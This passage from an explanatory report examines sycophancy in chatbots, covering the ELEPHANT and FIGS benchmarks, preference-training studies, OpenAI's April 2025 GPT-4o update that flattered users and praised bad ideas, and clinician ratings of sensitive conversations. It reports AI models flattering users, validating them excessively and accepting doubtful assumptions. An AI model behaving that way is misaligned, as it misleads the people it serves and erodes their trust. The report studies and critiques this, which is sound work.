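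The more validating replies are not necessarily sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, notes that ELEPHANT's validation label applies to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. "I'm so sorry about your dog. That's a hard morning" would probably get the label, although it isn't flattery. *FIGS* also reports that most of the replies its researchers wrote to avoid all three of ELEPHANT's labels failed the paper's own standard for appropriate validation. Cheng and colleagues also say that the right amount of validation depends on the context. For a developer interested in compassion, the validation label is more useful as a rough measure of warmth than as a count of faults.

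### Correlation and cause

None of these analyses shows that tone caused the preference. Suppose people choose the longer of two replies 60% of the time and don't care about warmth. If the warmer reply is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, it will win 56% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). A researcher who looked only at warmth would wrongly conclude that people prefer it. Better models may also write replies that are both warmer and more accurate, so accuracy could explain the preference. Findeis and colleagues explain that when they say people "encourage" a trait, they mean only a correlation.

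Statistical adjustment helps if researchers have measured the right things. Kyrychenko and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each reply and for the other attributes in the table, but not for length. A more direct test would randomly assign people to see a reply with or without one added condolence. To rule out length as the explanation, researchers could instead add an equally long sentence without any warmth in some pairs.

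Preference labels can greatly change how much a model validates people when the developer chooses the training pairs for that purpose. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The training pairs favoured the less validating reply where human advisers had not validated the user, and the more validating reply where they had. Before training, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did on the open-ended advice questions. After training, it validated them 12 points less often than people did.

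Ordinary preference training may have a much smaller effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of three open models from successive stages of training. The table gives their average ELEPHANT scores, which combine validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

| Model | Before training on example replies | After training on example replies | After preference training |
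|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all the increase in sycophancy came from training on example replies. Across this benchmark and two tests of agreement with users, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples is more to blame than people's preferences. Ariel and Laban similarly found that an OLMo model gave more empty comfort after learning from examples than after DPO.

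The three models are small, and their preference training did not use ongoing feedback from millions of users. Human preferences could also have influenced the models indirectly, if they learned from example replies written by chatbots that companies had already trained on preferences. The study is good evidence against assuming that preference labels caused a chatbot's effusive tone, but it can't rule out that they did so in a particular commercial chatbot.

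### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is the more detailed one.

According to that post, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

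The weighted sum used to combine rewards shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs ratings score it 3 points above. If the main reward has all the weight, the honest reply scores higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1, or 0.2 points. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

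The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small share of users who got it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

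OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let users opt into a trial and give feedback before a release.

The update's sycophancy is well established, since users posted many examples and OpenAI agreed with them. The explanation of its cause relies on OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed.

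Independent evidence suggests that GPT-4o was already very validating before the April update. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024 and found that it validated people seeking advice in about 78% of cases, compared with 22% for human advisers. The April changes therefore can't explain GPT-4o's general tendency to validate people, only what was new in the update.

The testers' impressions were better evidence than the users' approval in this case. But this is a single case, and nobody hears about releases that testers found slightly off and users went on to like. Still, users in a short trial can judge whether a reply pleases them more easily than whether constant agreement will serve them badly, so a developer has good reason to collect judgments from both testers and users.

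### Clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a more deliberate use of expert raters. Of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models for safety, and some gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired replies. It used these guides to train the model and measure the results.

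The desired replies are warm and also meet other requirements, such as not affirming a delusion and encouraging contact with other people. In one of the post's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges that the user is scared, says plainly that no outside force can steal thoughts, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

The company reported three kinds of result for the version of GPT-5 that it released on 3 October 2025.

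| Subject | Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians | Desired replies in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The headline claim of a 65% to 80% reduction comes from the first column. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The other two columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) identifies as the version of 15 August. All the figures come from OpenAI.

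They are also relative reductions, and the post doesn't give the share of replies that the clinicians judged undesired. A 39% fall could be from 50% of replies to 30.5%, or from 10% to 6.1%. The live figures are also uncertain because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged only one ordinary message in 10,000 would find about as many false cases as real ones. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change.

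Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no chance-corrected figure, such as kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician called half the replies desirable, but between about 0.09 and 0.28 if each called 80% of them desirable. The post doesn't report the actual proportions, how many clinicians rated each reply, or what happened when they disagreed.

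Disagreement between clinicians could mean that the improvement is understated, because random labeling errors make a reduction look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of replies at random. Two of them would then agree about 74.5% of the time, which is within the reported range. If the true rate of undesired replies fell from 30% to 10%, a reduction of two-thirds, the rate measured from their labels would fall from 36% to 22%, a reduction of only 39%.

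Shared errors are more worrying, because some clinicians may have both written ideal replies and judged the results. The post says only that each did one or more of the tasks. A stronger test would use clinicians who had no part in the training and didn't know which model wrote each reply.

### Judging current chatbots from outside

OpenAI's post omits much of what readers need to judge its tone ratings. It describes the taxonomies but doesn't print them, and it doesn't say whether clinicians scored warmth separately from safety or how their ratings affected the reward. A correct but cold reply and a kind one that affirms a delusion might both count as undesired, though they need opposite corrections. The company's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, sets goals for replies but isn't a scoring guide. Google's instructions on preachiness became public only through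 a leak.

Outsiders can instead measure the replies. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 prompts to successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies' models converged to a similar level of complimenting users, while OpenAI's models changed more in overall personality between versions than the others did. The researchers also mention a case from 2026 in which flawed personality training made OpenAI's models talk about goblins too often.

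They also compared two April 2025 versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the public release and an experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena. The experimental version was more enthusiastic in tone in almost every comparison, with a strength of 0.95, and was also much longer and more engaging. Anyone who chose the public model because of the experimental version's votes would have got a chatbot with a noticeably different manner. The comparison doesn't show that enthusiasm won the votes, since they also differed in length and formatting.

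A company's claim to have reduced sycophancy may not hold for every kind of sycophancy. OpenAI said it had minimised sycophancy in GPT-5, and Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 hedged less than most of the 11 models they tested when giving open-ended advice. But GPT-5 still validated people 44 percentage points more often than human advisers did, and it was the most likely of the 11 to accept a doubtful assumption in a user's message.

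How researchers access a model can affect such results too. Many tests use the API, while most people use an app with its own settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that how much a model affirms its users can differ between the two. A developer or regulator who wants to know how a chatbot treats someone in distress should therefore test the app that person would use.
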